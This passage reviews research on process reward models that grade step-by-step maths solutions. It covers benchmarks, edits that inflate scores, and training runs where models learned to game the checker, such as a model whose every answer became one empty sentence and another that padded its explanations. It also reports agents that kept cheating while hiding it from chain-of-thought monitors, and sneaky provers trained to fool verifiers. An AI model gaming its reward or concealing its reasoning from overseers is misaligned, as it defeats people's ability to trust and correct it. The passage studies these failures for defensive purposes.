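| o1-mini as judge (2024) | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |

PRMs have improved greatly since 2023. On MATH, Qwen's larger PRM locates the exact faulty step in 74.2% of flawed solutions, compared with about one in seven for random guessing, and wrongly flags 11.8% of sound solutions. GPRM, which has a fraction of the parameters, is slightly worse on average but better on the hardest problems. Both are well behind o1-mini, a general reasoning model from 2024 that could write out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Zhang and colleagues compared GPRM only with judges from around 2024, so their results probably understate how far PRMs trail the best general models of 2026.

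Qwen's lead is less conclusive because the same team built the benchmark and Qwen models wrote about two-thirds of its solutions. The tests also slightly favour PRMs whose scores are not probabilities, because testers first pick the threshold that works best for them on one part of the benchmark. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* uses the MATH part. Someone checking a new kind of problem has no labelled answers for choosing a threshold.

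The figures also allow a rough estimate of what a pass is worth. On Omni-MATH, Qwen's larger PRM passed 78.8% of sound solutions and failed to name the right step in 35.2% of flawed ones. It may have flagged some of those at the wrong step, so it passed at most 35.2% of flawed solutions. A pass therefore multiplies the odds that a solution is sound by at least

$\frac{0.788}{0.352}\approx 2.2$

which is close to the 2.25 in the invented example of Bayes' rule above. For a user with a hard problem and one solution, that is useful evidence but far from a guarantee.

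PRMBench tests for particular kinds of error. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward models, explains that language models altered solutions to create flawed steps, which people then checked. The errors fall into three groups: simplicity, soundness and sensitivity. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) describes the overall score as an average of one F1 for erroneous reasoning and another for correct reasoning, so it isn't comparable with a ProcessBench score. GPRM-14B gets 74.6, compared with 47.0 for Math-Shepherd's PRM and 70.3 for an early version of Gemini 2.0, the best general model in Zhang and colleagues' table. GPRM's two weakest categories, circular logic (64.8) and missing prerequisites (65.9), are both flaws in how steps connect.

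A third benchmark, DeltaBench, uses the much longer chains of thought that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 write. These models often try an approach, find that it fails and go back, which is hard to score correctly when a PRM is given only the steps so far. In a test by Zhang and colleagues, a PRM without access to later steps located the first error correctly 49.2% of the time, located it incorrectly 37.6% of the time, and missed it 13.2% of the time. Giving it the later steps cut the incorrect locations to 15.7%. The researchers attribute much of the improvement to detours that the PRM had wrongly marked as the first error.

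GPRM therefore reads the whole solution, along with its own verdicts on earlier steps, and writes a short analysis before judging each step. Reading the whole solution is reasonable when it openly abandons a failed attempt, because the final argument doesn't depend on that attempt. But in the triangle example, the solution silently repairs a false line, and the correct ending could make that line look harmless.

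### Edits that should not matter

Benchmarks like these test whether a PRM notices errors. Shihab and colleagues, who ran the padding experiment described earlier, tested whether its scores stay the same when only irrelevant details change. They had a Llama model write five solutions to each of 1,000 problems. The model then planted an error near the middle of half the solutions and carried it through to a wrong answer.

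After removing unusable cases, the team had 4,687 solutions and edited each in three ways. The first edit adds sentences that restate what is already known. The second swaps steps that don't depend on each other. In a solution that computes a = 2·3 = 6, then b = 5 − 1 = 4, and then a + b = 10, it would swap the first two steps. The third adds words such as "clearly" and "by definition". None of these edits changes whether a solution is sound.

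The table gives the correlation between each PRM's scores and correctness before the edits, and how much each edit reduced that correlation. A correlation of 1 would mean the scores separate right from wrong perfectly, and 0 would mean they carry no information about correctness.

| PRM | Before | Drop with restatements | Drop with reordering | Drop with "clearly" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | 0.381 | 0.128 | 0.152 | 0.011 |
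| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 0.434 | 0.089 | 0.035 | 0.015 |
| Skywork | 0.412 | 0.048 | 0.115 | 0.020 |
| DeepSeek-Math-PRM | 0.395 | 0.093 | 0.049 | 0.010 |
| RLHFlow | 0.100 | −0.059 | −0.014 | 0.002 |

Even before the edits, the correlations were modest. The solutions were fairly ordinary text, since no model had written them to get a high PRM score. Reordering reduced Math-Shepherd's correlation from 0.381 to 0.229 and raised its score by more than a tenth in 32.8% of cases. The weaknesses differ between PRMs. Qwen's PRM had the highest correlation before the edits, but its scores were the easiest to inflate with restatements.

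That inflation exceeded a tenth in 47.6% of cases and is the effect of padding on averages described earlier. The same edit lowered Math-Shepherd's average score by 0.027, but the score's correlation with correctness still dropped because the size of the change varied between solutions.

However, Shihab and colleagues averaged the step scores for every PRM, whereas Wang and colleagues use the minimum and the Qwen team uses the product. Extra steps can't raise a minimum or a product unless they also change the scores of the other steps. The 47.6% therefore applies to Qwen's PRM with averaged scores, and a developer who follows the Qwen team's method should see a much smaller effect.

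Reordering is better evidence against the PRMs themselves, since the mean of the same steps can change only if their individual scores do. The paper's second theorem treats the change as random noise, unrelated to correctness or to the original scores. If the original scores have variance σ² and the noise has variance τ², the correlation shrinks by the factor

$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\tau^2}}$

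The noise would need about 1.8 times the variance of the original scores to explain Math-Shepherd's whole drop. In the paper's plot, solutions with planted errors moved towards higher scores while correct ones stayed roughly where they were, which suggests a more worrying explanation than noise.

Some of the drop may come from bad edits. People checked a sample of 500 edited solutions and found that 11.3% of the reorderings had damaged the reasoning. Shihab and colleagues removed the invalid cases they found, but nobody checked the rest by hand. They also tried to detect the edits by taking the lower of the PRM's score and a general model's score. This caught 34% of the reordered solutions and 19% of the padded ones, with a false alarm rate of about one in twenty.

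Song and colleagues think that PRMs give high scores to steps like the impossible constraint because of features unrelated to correctness, such as style, length or familiar phrases, which labellers tended to favour. They looked for such features in the PRM's internal activity by comparing steps it had wrongly scored high with normal ones. Correcting the scores for these features improved final accuracy on GSM8K and MATH. If they are right, the features must be subtler than a few confident words, at least for the PRMs in the table, since "clearly" had only a small effect.

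The 0.973 also came from a system that builds solutions by search. At every step, the system extends several partial solutions, scores them with the PRM and keeps the best. It is likely to keep a false step with a score that high in each round, even if the PRM rarely makes such a mistake.

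## What happens when a model is trained or selected to satisfy the checker

A search that keeps the highest-scoring steps gives a checker's rare mistakes many chances to matter. Choosing among complete derivations has the same effect. Suppose a checker passes only 2% of flawed derivations, which is far better than the PRMs above can manage. If a system samples 100 flawed derivations and the verdicts are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

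$1-0.98^{100}\approx 0.87$

The verdicts on one problem are unlikely to be independent, because a model often makes the same mistake in many of its attempts. So 87% is an upper limit for an average miss rate of 2%. At the other extreme, if 2% of problems lead to a flaw that the checker always misses, and the rest lead to flaws it always catches, the chance that a flawed derivation passes is 2% whether the model makes one attempt or 100.

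The danger is greatest on problems the model can't solve. Suppose 70% of a model's derivations are sound on half of all problems, and none are sound on the other half. The checker passes 90% of sound derivations and 2% of flawed ones. If the model writes one derivation and it passes, it is 96% likely to be sound. If the system writes 100 and shows the user one that passed, and the verdicts are independent, that likelihood drops to 53%, because nearly every problem now produces a pass, including most of those the model can't solve. The number of passes would distinguish the two kinds of problem, since about 64 derivations would pass on a solvable problem and about 2 on an unsolvable one. A system that shows only its best solution discards this information.

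### How training changes what a pass means

Selection leaves the model as it was, but training changes what it writes. In most of the experiments below, developers used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. The model writes a group of solutions to one problem, the checker scores them, and each solution gets an advantage

$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma}$

where rᵢ is its score, r̄ is the group's average and σ is the standard deviation of the scores. Training then makes text with a positive advantage more likely and text with a negative one less likely.

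Suppose four solutions are all wrong and score 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.5. The last one gets an advantage of 1.7, so the model learns to write more solutions like it, though it is no closer to sound than the others. Whatever earned the extra 0.4, whether a confident tone, an extra step or a missing one, will become more common in the model's solutions. This can happen even if nobody intends to deceive and the model has no information that a checker exists.

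In the earlier Bayes' rule example, a pass raised the user's confidence from 70% to 84%. If the model is trained until its flawed derivations pass as often as its sound ones, a pass leaves the user's confidence at 70%. The PRM hasn't changed, and would still get the same score on ProcessBench because the benchmark's solutions are fixed. A benchmark score from before training therefore can't show how much a pass should raise the user's confidence afterwards.

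### Reward without right answers

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested this on open PRMs from Skywork and Qwen. Skywork's PRMs predict eventual success, so they used the last step's score as the score for the whole solution. Qwen's PRM is meant to find the first error, so for that one they used the lowest step score.

Before training anything, the researchers had GPT-4o edit ProcessBench solutions in eight ways. Four of the edits leave the reasoning intact and should not affect the score, while the other four should lower it sharply. The table shows the average change in score for each developer's 7-billion-parameter PRM.

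| Edit | Qwen | Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrase the steps | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Add words | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Cut words | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reorder text within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Swap in an unrelated question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Change the numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Insert an unjustified assumption | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Delete the question | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Both PRMs ignored changes of wording, as they should. (Shihab and colleagues found larger effects when they swapped whole steps.) But Skywork's PRM deducted little for assumptions with no basis in the problem, such as "a and b are both greater than 20". Qwen's PRM usually deducted nearly the whole score for these assumptions, but a substantial minority of the altered solutions kept their high scores.

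The paper reports conflicting results for the swapped question. In its text and plots, Skywork's PRM typically deducts about 0.8 and Qwen's barely changes its score, but in the appendix averages, shown here, Qwen's PRM deducts more than Skywork's. Under either set of results, at least one of the PRMs often gives a high score to a solution to a different problem.

The team also searched for short token strings that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. This worked well against a small Skywork PRM but poorly against the two larger PRMs.

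They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on problems from AIME, a competition for strong American high-school students. The PRM's score was the only reward. With Skywork's 1.5-billion-parameter PRM, the average reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, but the share of correct answers stayed near zero, peaking at 3–4%.

To find out what had earned the reward, Tiwari and colleagues took the trained model's solutions to a new set of AIME problems and rephrased them without changing the mathematics. The untrained model had averaged 0.246 on these problems and the trained one averaged 0.641. Rephrasing brought that down to 0.472, so the share of the gain that depended on wording was

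$\frac{0.641-0.472}{0.641-0.246}\approx 43\%$

Rephrasing ordinary solutions had lowered scores from Skywork's larger PRM by only 0.02 on average, so rephrasing itself probably doesn't explain the loss. Tiwari and colleagues attribute the other 57% of the gain to content, but that content need not be correct. Few answers were right in training, so most of the content was probably elaborate and wrong.

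With Qwen's PRM, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The model had learned to answer every problem with one sentence, "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

Tiwari and colleagues conclude that current PRMs detect fluency rather than verify reasoning. That describes the Skywork run better than the Qwen run. The sentence that earned 1.0 contains no false step, so an exact checker would have passed it too. It failed another condition for soundness, that the last line must answer the question. A developer can fix this by giving no reward to a solution without an answer, though the model might then learn to write only the minimum needed to earn the reward.

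The experiment was also close to a worst case. A small model trained only on problems it could hardly ever solve, so there were almost no sound solutions to reward.

### Checkers with known errors

Tiwari and colleagues could compare the reward only with final answers, because nobody had an exact measure of the reasoning itself. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task where the reasoning can be measured exactly. A model has to explain why a set of access rules allows or blocks an AI agent's request. Each request has ten features, such as the tool, the target domain and the user's role. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so a program can work out exactly which features determine each decision.

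Suppose the rules block a request because it sends personal data to an outside domain, and those two features are enough to settle the matter. An explanation that cites just those two scores 1. An explanation that cites all ten includes everything it needs, but only a fifth of what it cites is relevant. The exact checker combines the two measures as an F1, so this explanation scores

$\frac{2\times 1\times 0.2}{1+0.2}\approx 0.33$

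The checker also takes off points for excessive length and for stating the wrong decision.

The researchers then built seven worse checkers, each with one known defect. One checks only whether the explanation states the right decision. A sufficiency checker tests whether the cited features are enough to settle the decision, but does not penalise irrelevant ones. A recall checker rewards citing the needed features and also does not penalise extras. Of the other four, one misreads citations at random, one confuses similar features, one uses an outdated copy of the rules with one rule missing, and one has a language model read the explanation.

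Before training, the team measured each checker's selection error, the chance that it prefers the worse of two explanations, counting ties as half. They then used each checker as the reward for training a 4-billion-parameter model, while the exact checker scored every explanation in the background. The model started with a true score of 0.731 on unfamiliar rules. Where the table gives two results, they come from separate runs.

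| Checker used as reward | Selection error | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Sufficiency | 0.208 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall | 0.132 | 0.692 |
| Decision only | 0.504 | 0.714 |
| Misreads 15% of features | 0.143 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Confuses similar features | 0.030 | 0.844, 0.806 |

In the first sufficiency run, the flawed checker gave the trained model 0.940, while the model's true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The model had learned to pad its explanations, and one from late in training cited eight features when only three mattered. Shihab and colleagues had padded solutions by hand, but this model learned to do it within 150 training steps, even though its explanations didn't get longer.

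The decision-only checker failed in another way. Nearly every explanation stated the right decision, so in 137 of the 150 steps all the scores within each group were equal, the advantages were zero, and the model received no training signal.

Some checker errors did no clear harm. The model trained with an outdated copy of the rules as the reward reached 0.875 and 0.840, about as good as with the exact checker, although the outdated checker scored explanations more than 0.3 too low. GRPO compares solutions within a group, so a checker that scores them all too low by the same amount gives the same advantages as an accurate one. A checker that confused similar features did little damage for much the same reason, though one of its two runs fell slightly outside the range the team had defined as harmless.

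The language model judge, a version of Claude Haiku, also did well, with a final true score of 0.865. The team had informally expected the model to exploit the judge, because the judge gave explanations 0.884 at the start when their true average was 0.731. But a separate audit found a selection error of only 0.090, with scores slightly too low on average. This was a single run with a single judge, so it doesn't show that such judges are generally safe.

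A checker can therefore be good enough for training and still mislead a user. If it scores everything too high by the same amount, the model still learns what it should, but the user sees a score of 0.9 when it should be 0.6.

In the original experiment, checkers that scored too high did about 2.3 times as much damage as those that scored too low, for the same amount of misranking in the training signal. Scoring too high rewards a bad habit that the model can adopt, while scoring too low mostly wastes good examples. Arunkumar and colleagues recommend measuring selection error before training and preferring a checker that scores too low to one that scores too high. Rollout labels are a concern because they can give high scores to false steps that are easy to repair.

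The team repeated the sufficiency test with other software, a second model and various settings. The true score was lower with the sufficiency checker than with exact rewards in all ten comparisons, by more than two standard errors in seven. But the losses ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, smaller than the original 0.218, and none of the explanations the team tested accounts for the difference.

The audit uses texts that the researchers prepared, including padded ones, so it can only show that a checker is open to tricks they have thought of. For mathematical derivations, nobody has a comparable list of tricks or an exact checker to compare with.

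### Training the checker on deliberate errors

One response is to have another model look for the tricks. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) trains two 8-billion-parameter Llama models, a generator and a PRM, against each other. The generator tries to alter a correct step from a worked solution so that the step is wrong but the PRM still accepts it. It earns 1 point if it succeeds, 0 if the PRM catches the error, and −1 if the step is still correct. The PRM gains a point for each right verdict and loses one for each wrong one.

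The generator and the PRM take turns training. Half of the PRM's examples are correct steps, and the rest come from current and earlier versions of the generator, so that the PRM can still detect older kinds of errors. In a problem about dice, the generator began by miscounting the odd faces. Later it misread the conditions of the problem, and by the end it took a plain average of probabilities where the problem needed a weighted one.

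Juneja and colleagues used the PRM to guide four larger models through five sets of mathematics problems, with up to five candidates for each step. They report an average gain of 3.4 percentage points over the strongest other PRM, but the unweighted average of their printed results is about 2.3 points. In one calculus problem, a solver cancelled a factor that was zero at the point in question and still got the right answer. The adversarially trained PRM flagged the step, but the rival PRM, which had learned from search results, did not.

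They also used PRMs as the reward for training, which is a harder test. A 12-billion-parameter Gemma model began at 76.8% on MATH problems. Its score rose to 80.0% when trained on final answers, 83.0% with the rival PRM, and 86.8% with the adversarially trained PRM. So rewarding PRM scores doesn't always lead to collapse, even with an ordinary PRM. But the paper's main results don't compare reward with accuracy during training, so they don't show whether the model also learned to raise its PRM scores in ways unrelated to correctness.

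The PRM's error labels also come from a program that compares the altered step with the reference solution, using features such as similarity of wording, matching numbers and the order of operations. The program may mark a valid but unusual step as wrong, and a PRM trained on its labels will learn the same bias.

### Letting the final answer overrule the steps

Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026), in *VeriGate*, leave the PRM unchanged but limit when it affects the reward. Their training system uses a program to check the final answers in each group of solutions. If some answers are right and others wrong, only the answers determine the reward. If all are wrong, the answers alone would give GRPO nothing to learn from, so the system uses the PRM. If all are right, it does not use the PRM.

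Groups with no right answer are common. If a model had a 5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, about two in three groups of eight attempts would contain no right answer. Before training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model in the study failed every attempt on 45.6% of its MATH training problems.

When the PRM does count, each step is credited with its own score and those of all later steps in the same solution:

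$c_j=\sum_{k=j}^{S} r_k$

where S is the number of steps. The system then subtracts the group's average from these totals and divides by their standard deviation. If the model finds a phrase that raises every total in the group by the same amount, the subtraction cancels the gain. Agrawal and colleagues prove this, but the proof covers only uniform changes. A solution that inflates its score more than its rivals still gains. The formula also seems to invite padding, because every extra step with a positive score adds to the totals of the steps before it.

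The table shows the percentage of right answers after training with Qwen's PRM. "PRM only" means the product of the step scores replaced the answer check.

| Reward | 1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5B, MATH | 7B, GSM8K | 7B, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | 71.1 | 39.8 | 92.3 | 61.7 |
| PRM only | 31.2 | 14.2 | 92.0 | 61.0 |
| VeriGate | 72.1 | 41.6 | 92.3 | 62.3 |

Training on the PRM alone badly damaged the small model but barely affected the larger one, and it isn't obvious why. The larger model failed every attempt on almost as many training problems (41.7%) as the small one, so the reason can't simply be that it had far fewer such problems to learn bad behavior from.

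The gate clearly works, since adding it to the PRM-only method brought the small model back to 71.0% on GSM8K. The benefit of the PRM is less clear. Agrawal and colleagues report improvements of about 20% and 12% over training on final answers, but these are averages of relative gains across six test sets. In percentage points, the average gains were about 3.0 and 1.6.

They also scored the trained models' solutions with Math-Shepherd, a PRM that wasn't used in training. The model trained on Qwen's PRM alone averaged 0.51 on that PRM and 0.03 on Math-Shepherd. The VeriGate model averaged 0.20 on Qwen's PRM and 0.14 on Math-Shepherd. A large gap between scores from the PRM used for the reward and scores from another PRM is a useful warning sign. VeriGate's more even scores don't prove that its reasoning was sound, though, since each model got fewer than 2% of the answers right in this comparison.

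VeriGate protects the accuracy of final answers but not the soundness of derivations. Whenever a group contains both right and wrong answers, a right answer earns the reward even if it comes from two errors that cancel. The method also needs problems with known answers, so it can't help with proofs, which have no separate final answer to check.

### Making solutions easy to check

Prover-verifier games train the writer and the checker together to encourage solutions that a weaker checker can judge. Early versions dealt only with yes-or-no questions. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner et al., 2024) applied the idea to grade-school mathematics. A small verifier learned to predict whether solutions were correct. A "helpful" prover earned reward for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and a "sneaky" prover earned reward for wrong solutions that convinced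 it.

People with limited time also judged the solutions. As training went on, they became more accurate on the helpful prover's solutions and less accurate on the sneaky prover's. The drop in accuracy is direct evidence that training against an automatic checker can produce errors that people also miss. The researchers rewarded wrong answers on purpose, so the result doesn't show how often such errors would arise by accident.

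A model trained to be easy to check solved fewer problems than one trained only to be correct. The method also needed known answers to train the verifier, and Kirchner and colleagues hoped that later work could use few or none.

*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) addresses the loss of performance by training a solver only to be correct and using a translator to turn its solution into a form that the weaker checker can follow. The paper proves that the game's equilibria are exactly the translators that are both checkable and faithful to the solver's solution, and it reports stable training with no loss of accuracy. Faithfulness matters because a translator that repaired or hid the solver's mistakes would defeat the purpose of the check. However, the proof doesn't guarantee that training will reach an equilibrium, which is a state in which neither side can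 gain by changing.

### Keeping graders away from the chain of thought

Process supervision rewards a model for what it writes in its chain of thought, and some leading developers now try to avoid this. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out early guidelines for reinforcement learning runs. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, one guideline is that automated graders should not see the model's step-by-step reasoning, so that models don't learn to evade monitoring.

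The aim is to preserve monitorability, which OpenAI's *evaluating chain of thought monitorability* defines as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about a model's behaviour, such as deception. A model that writes down its plan to cheat is easy to catch. If a grader lowers the reward whenever it detects such a plan, the model can avoid the penalty by not cheating or by not writing the plan down. In *CoT Monitoring*, an OpenAI paper from 2025, agents under strong pressure of this kind often kept cheating but stopped mentioning it.

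Developers have accidentally broken their own rule against letting graders see chains of thought during training. OpenAI disclosed in May 2026 that this had happened during some of the training of several models, including GPT-5.4 mini. OpenAI's analysis found no clear loss of monitorability, but the company still expects a loss under enough pressure and has kept the policy. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agreed with the analysis. A similar error at Anthropic exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function during training of the model Mythos, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, and also affected two other models.

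In 2023, OpenAI presented rewarding reasoning that humans endorse as a benefit for alignment. The newer policy doesn't exactly contradict that, because a PRM for mathematics checks for false steps, while a monitor checks for signs of misbehaviour, which may appear in valid reasoning. But training against any grader that reads the chain of thought encourages the model to write what the grader rewards, and the model may then leave out abandoned attempts and doubts that would have helped a monitor.

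A developer can partly avoid the conflict by leaving the model's reasoning ungraded and applying the step-level check only to a separate derivation that the model then writes as part of its answer. That derivation need not show how the model reached the answer, and the model is still under pressure to make it satisfy the checker.

Another option is to use the PRM only to choose among finished solutions. This puts no training pressure on the chain of thought unless the developer later trains the model on the chosen solutions. But it brings back the risk of sampling until a flawed solution passes.

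By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described monitorability as something the company measures both during training and before release.

### From crude failures to subtle proofs

Most of the failures in these experiments are easy to spot. Any reader would reject a solution that consists of one introductory sentence, and padding is easy to see when someone looks for it. The models had between 1.5 and 12 billion parameters, a small fraction of the size of leading models. None of these studies shows a highly capable model learning to satisfy a step-level check by writing a proof with one subtle false step that a strong checker misses.

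Greater capability could make this more or less likely. The 7-billion-parameter model in the VeriGate study hardly suffered from training on PRM scores alone, and the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model improved. A model that can find sound solutions needs fewer tricks to earn its reward. But a model may need some skill before it can exploit a checker. When Arunkumar and colleagues gave one of their models more preliminary training, the loss from the sufficiency checker rose from 0.017, which could have been chance, to 0.087. *CoT Monitoring* also reported, anecdotally and not for proofs, that agents found hacks that were more complex and harder to detect as OpenAI scaled up reinforcement learning.

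A model can get more answers right and still write more unsound derivations. Uesato and colleagues found that two training methods gave similar accuracy but very different trace error. Juneja and colleagues do not report trace error for the models they trained with PRM rewards, so the rise in accuracy to 86.8% is weak evidence about whether the derivations are sound.

The mistakes made by Juneja and colleagues' PRM suggest what a capable model could exploit. The PRM accepted a step in which GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model, applied the alternating series test to a series whose terms did not alternate in sign one by one. The test shows that a series converges if its terms alternate in sign and shrink steadily towards zero. The PRM also accepted an inequality that a solver had applied outside the range where it holds. Juneja and colleagues suspect that their generator was too small to produce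 such errors, so the PRM never learned to detect them. GPT-OSS-120B had not trained against this PRM, and the only pressure on its solution came from choosing among at most five versions of each step.

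## How well people and strong models find the false step

A good mathematician might catch the errors that Juneja and colleagues' PRM missed, such as applying a theorem where its conditions fail. A developer could therefore have derivations checked by people who know the subject or by the strongest general models. But measuring how well these checkers do requires derivations whose first false step is already known, and finding that step is hard even for experts.

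### Disagreement over where the error is

In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) used 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each wrote a numbered solution to every question, for a total of 237 solutions. The researchers planted no errors, so all the flaws were the models' own.

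The first false step was the earliest one that made a false claim about the problem, about the physics or mathematics, or about the solution's own earlier reasoning. Trying an approach and abandoning it did not count as a false step, but a false claim made along the way did, even if the model later corrected it. In an example from the instructions, a problem says that a body starts from height R, but step 2 of the solution says 2R and the later steps keep using 2R. The first false step is step 2, even though a separate mistake in step 7 determines the final number.

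The labels mark an omitted derivation or an unsupported claim as an error only if it led to something false. They therefore leave out some of the flaws between steps described earlier, such as a smuggled premise that is true.

Physicists labelled 174 of the 237 solutions. Separately, Claude Opus 4.8 labelled all 237, GPT-5.5 challenged those labels and produced its own, and Claude gave a final verdict. The lead author then settled the disagreements without seeing who had proposed which label.

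On solutions that both had labelled, the physicists and the models agreed 95.6% of the time on whether the final answer was right and 79.3% of the time on whether there was an error. When both named a first false step, they chose the same one 51.4% of the time, compared with 15.1% for random choice. In a pilot with six human annotators and 18 solutions, two annotators agreed on whether there was an error 86% of the time but on the exact step only 43% of the time, or 64% if neighbouring steps counted as a match.

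In the final labels, 130 solutions had a right answer and no error, 83 had a wrong answer, and 24 had a right answer despite a false step.

### Eight models without the answer

Eight models then checked each complete solution without access to the right answer. Each model had to mark the solution as sound or flawed and, if flawed, identify the first false step. Balanced accuracy, in the last column, averages the share of flawed solutions a model flags and the share of sound ones it passes, so guessing scores 0.5.

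| Model | Flawed solutions missed | Sound solutions flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 2.8% | 92.2% | 0.525 |
| Qwen3-32B | 32.4% | 62.0% | 0.528 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.7% | 26.4% | 0.540 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35.2% | 45.7% | 0.595 |
| Grok 4.3 | 57.4% | 16.3% | 0.632 |
| Kimi K3 | 61.1% | 10.1% | 0.644 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.1% | 17.8% | 0.795 |
| Fable 5 | 27.4% | 3.9% | 0.844 |

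DeepSeek V4 Flash missed the fewest errors, but only because it flagged nearly everything. Kimi K3 had little time to reason, to save money, so it can probably do better than it did here. The average balanced accuracy was 0.637.

About 55% of the solutions were sound. Fable 5, the best of the eight models, passed 96.1% of the sound solutions and 27.4% of the flawed ones, so a pass from it multiplies the odds that a solution is sound by about 3.5 and raises the probability from 55% to 81%. Almost one in five of the solutions it passed therefore had a false step. With the average pass rates of all eight models, a pass raises the probability to only 68%.

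Locating the false step was harder than detecting an error. On average, the models named the labelled step in 26.1% of flawed solutions, named an earlier step in 14.7%, named a later one in 20.9%, and missed the error in 38.3%. Some of the locations that differed from the label may be defensible, given how often the experts disagreed. Even on the 19 solutions where the physicists, the labelling models and the final label all agreed, the eight models named the right step only 38.2% of the time.

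A checker may name a step after the false one because an error often becomes visible only through its consequences. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) describes how, when checkers work through a solution in order, the first part they reject may be where an earlier error shows. In the falling-body example, a reader who overlooks the 2R in step 2 may object only when the final speed looks too high.

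### One step at a time

Yeadon and colleagues also tested the same models with a method much like step-level checking. Each model saw only the problem and the solution up to the current step. It was told to assume that the earlier steps had already been checked, and to decide whether the current step introduced the first error. A solution failed if any of its steps failed.

| | Whole solution | One step at a time |
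|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 0.637 | 0.614 |
| First false step named exactly | 26.1% | 19.6% |
| Flawed solutions missed | 38.3% | 42.2% |

The averages imply that the eight models together flagged roughly 35% of sound solutions under both methods, so the overall loss came mainly from errors they no longer noticed. False alarms should build up when a checker gives ten verdicts instead of one, and they clearly hurt some models. DeepSeek V4 Flash still flagged about 82% of sound solutions, while Fable 5 flagged only 3.3% even when it judged every step separately.

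The test hid the later steps, split up the text and required many verdicts all at once, so Yeadon and colleagues don't claim to know which change mattered. They think models rely on the end of a solution as a clue. If a solution ends with a negative mass, for example, someone who has the whole solution knows there must be a false step above and can go back to look for it. A checker following the one-step instructions decides only whether the last line introduces an error, and that line may follow correctly from the one before.

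People have found false steps more often with a stepwise display. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) asked 125 undergraduates to check solutions to grade-school word problems. Each student checked ten solutions of four to seven steps, and nine of the ten solutions contained a planted error. Students who saw one step at a time correctly identified the false step 79.3% of the time, compared with 66.1% for students who read plain text.

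However, the second group also had the problem and a summary of its quantities beside the solution, with matching colours for each quantity. A third group had the same aids with a solution written as lines of pseudocode. They could play through the lines in order but weren't restricted to one at a time, and they scored 80.1%, so the aids may explain most of the improvement. Unlike the models in the physics study, the students could also move back and forth before giving one verdict on the whole solution.

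The students who read the solutions as plain text judged 73.5% of them correctly as right or wrong. Because 90% of the solutions were flawed, calling every one wrong would have scored 90%. The students must have passed between 18% and 29% of the flawed solutions, which shows that unaided readers can miss errors even in arithmetic they had all learned years before.

A reader who checks a solution step by step may lose sight of the overall plan. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) compared six ways of presenting GPT-5 solutions that were about four steps long. Some solutions were plain step-by-step text, while others stated a plan before carrying it out. Fifty people looked for planted errors in both kinds.

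People liked the format with a plan best, but with it they identified the flawed step in only 57.1% of cases and wrongly flagged 19.2% of sound solutions. With plain steps, they identified it in 95.5% of cases and wrongly flagged 7.7% of sound solutions. On short problems, an explicit plan didn't help people find errors and may have distracted them.

These percentages are rough, because each person judged each format only once in this part of the study. If about half of them saw a sound version, the difference in false alarms between the two formats is only about three people. Each person also saw the same problem in all six formats, some sound and some flawed, so seeing one version could have helped them find the error in another. This may partly explain why the score for plain steps was so much higher than in the study by Zhou and colleagues.

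Readers probably get tired in a long derivation, or become less suspicious after twenty correct lines, but solutions of four to seven steps are too short to test either idea. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) describes one person working on a 97-step solution with software that marks suspected errors and draws the dependencies between steps. The display showed that the final answer had inherited an error, and she followed the links back to the step where it started. She didn't have to find it by reading the 97 lines in order, but one successful case doesn't show how often the method works.

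### How experts read, and whether they do

Training in mathematics seems to change where people look when they check a proof. According to *Mathematical Proofs 101* (2018), Inglis and Alcock (2012) tracked the eye movements of undergraduates and academic mathematicians while they judged whether arguments were valid. The mathematicians rejected every argument that had a clear mistake, while the undergraduates rejected about half of them. The undergraduates spent more of their time on the formulae, and the mathematicians spent more of theirs checking whether each step followed from the previous one.

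That habit should help with flaws that lie between steps, since a reader who looks only at the formulae may find each one correct. But the experts did not differ significantly from the other group when the validity of an argument was debatable. Neither group appeared to "zoom out", or step back to consider the argument as a whole. Inglis and Alcock noted that mathematicians' accounts of how they evaluate proofs can differ from what they do.

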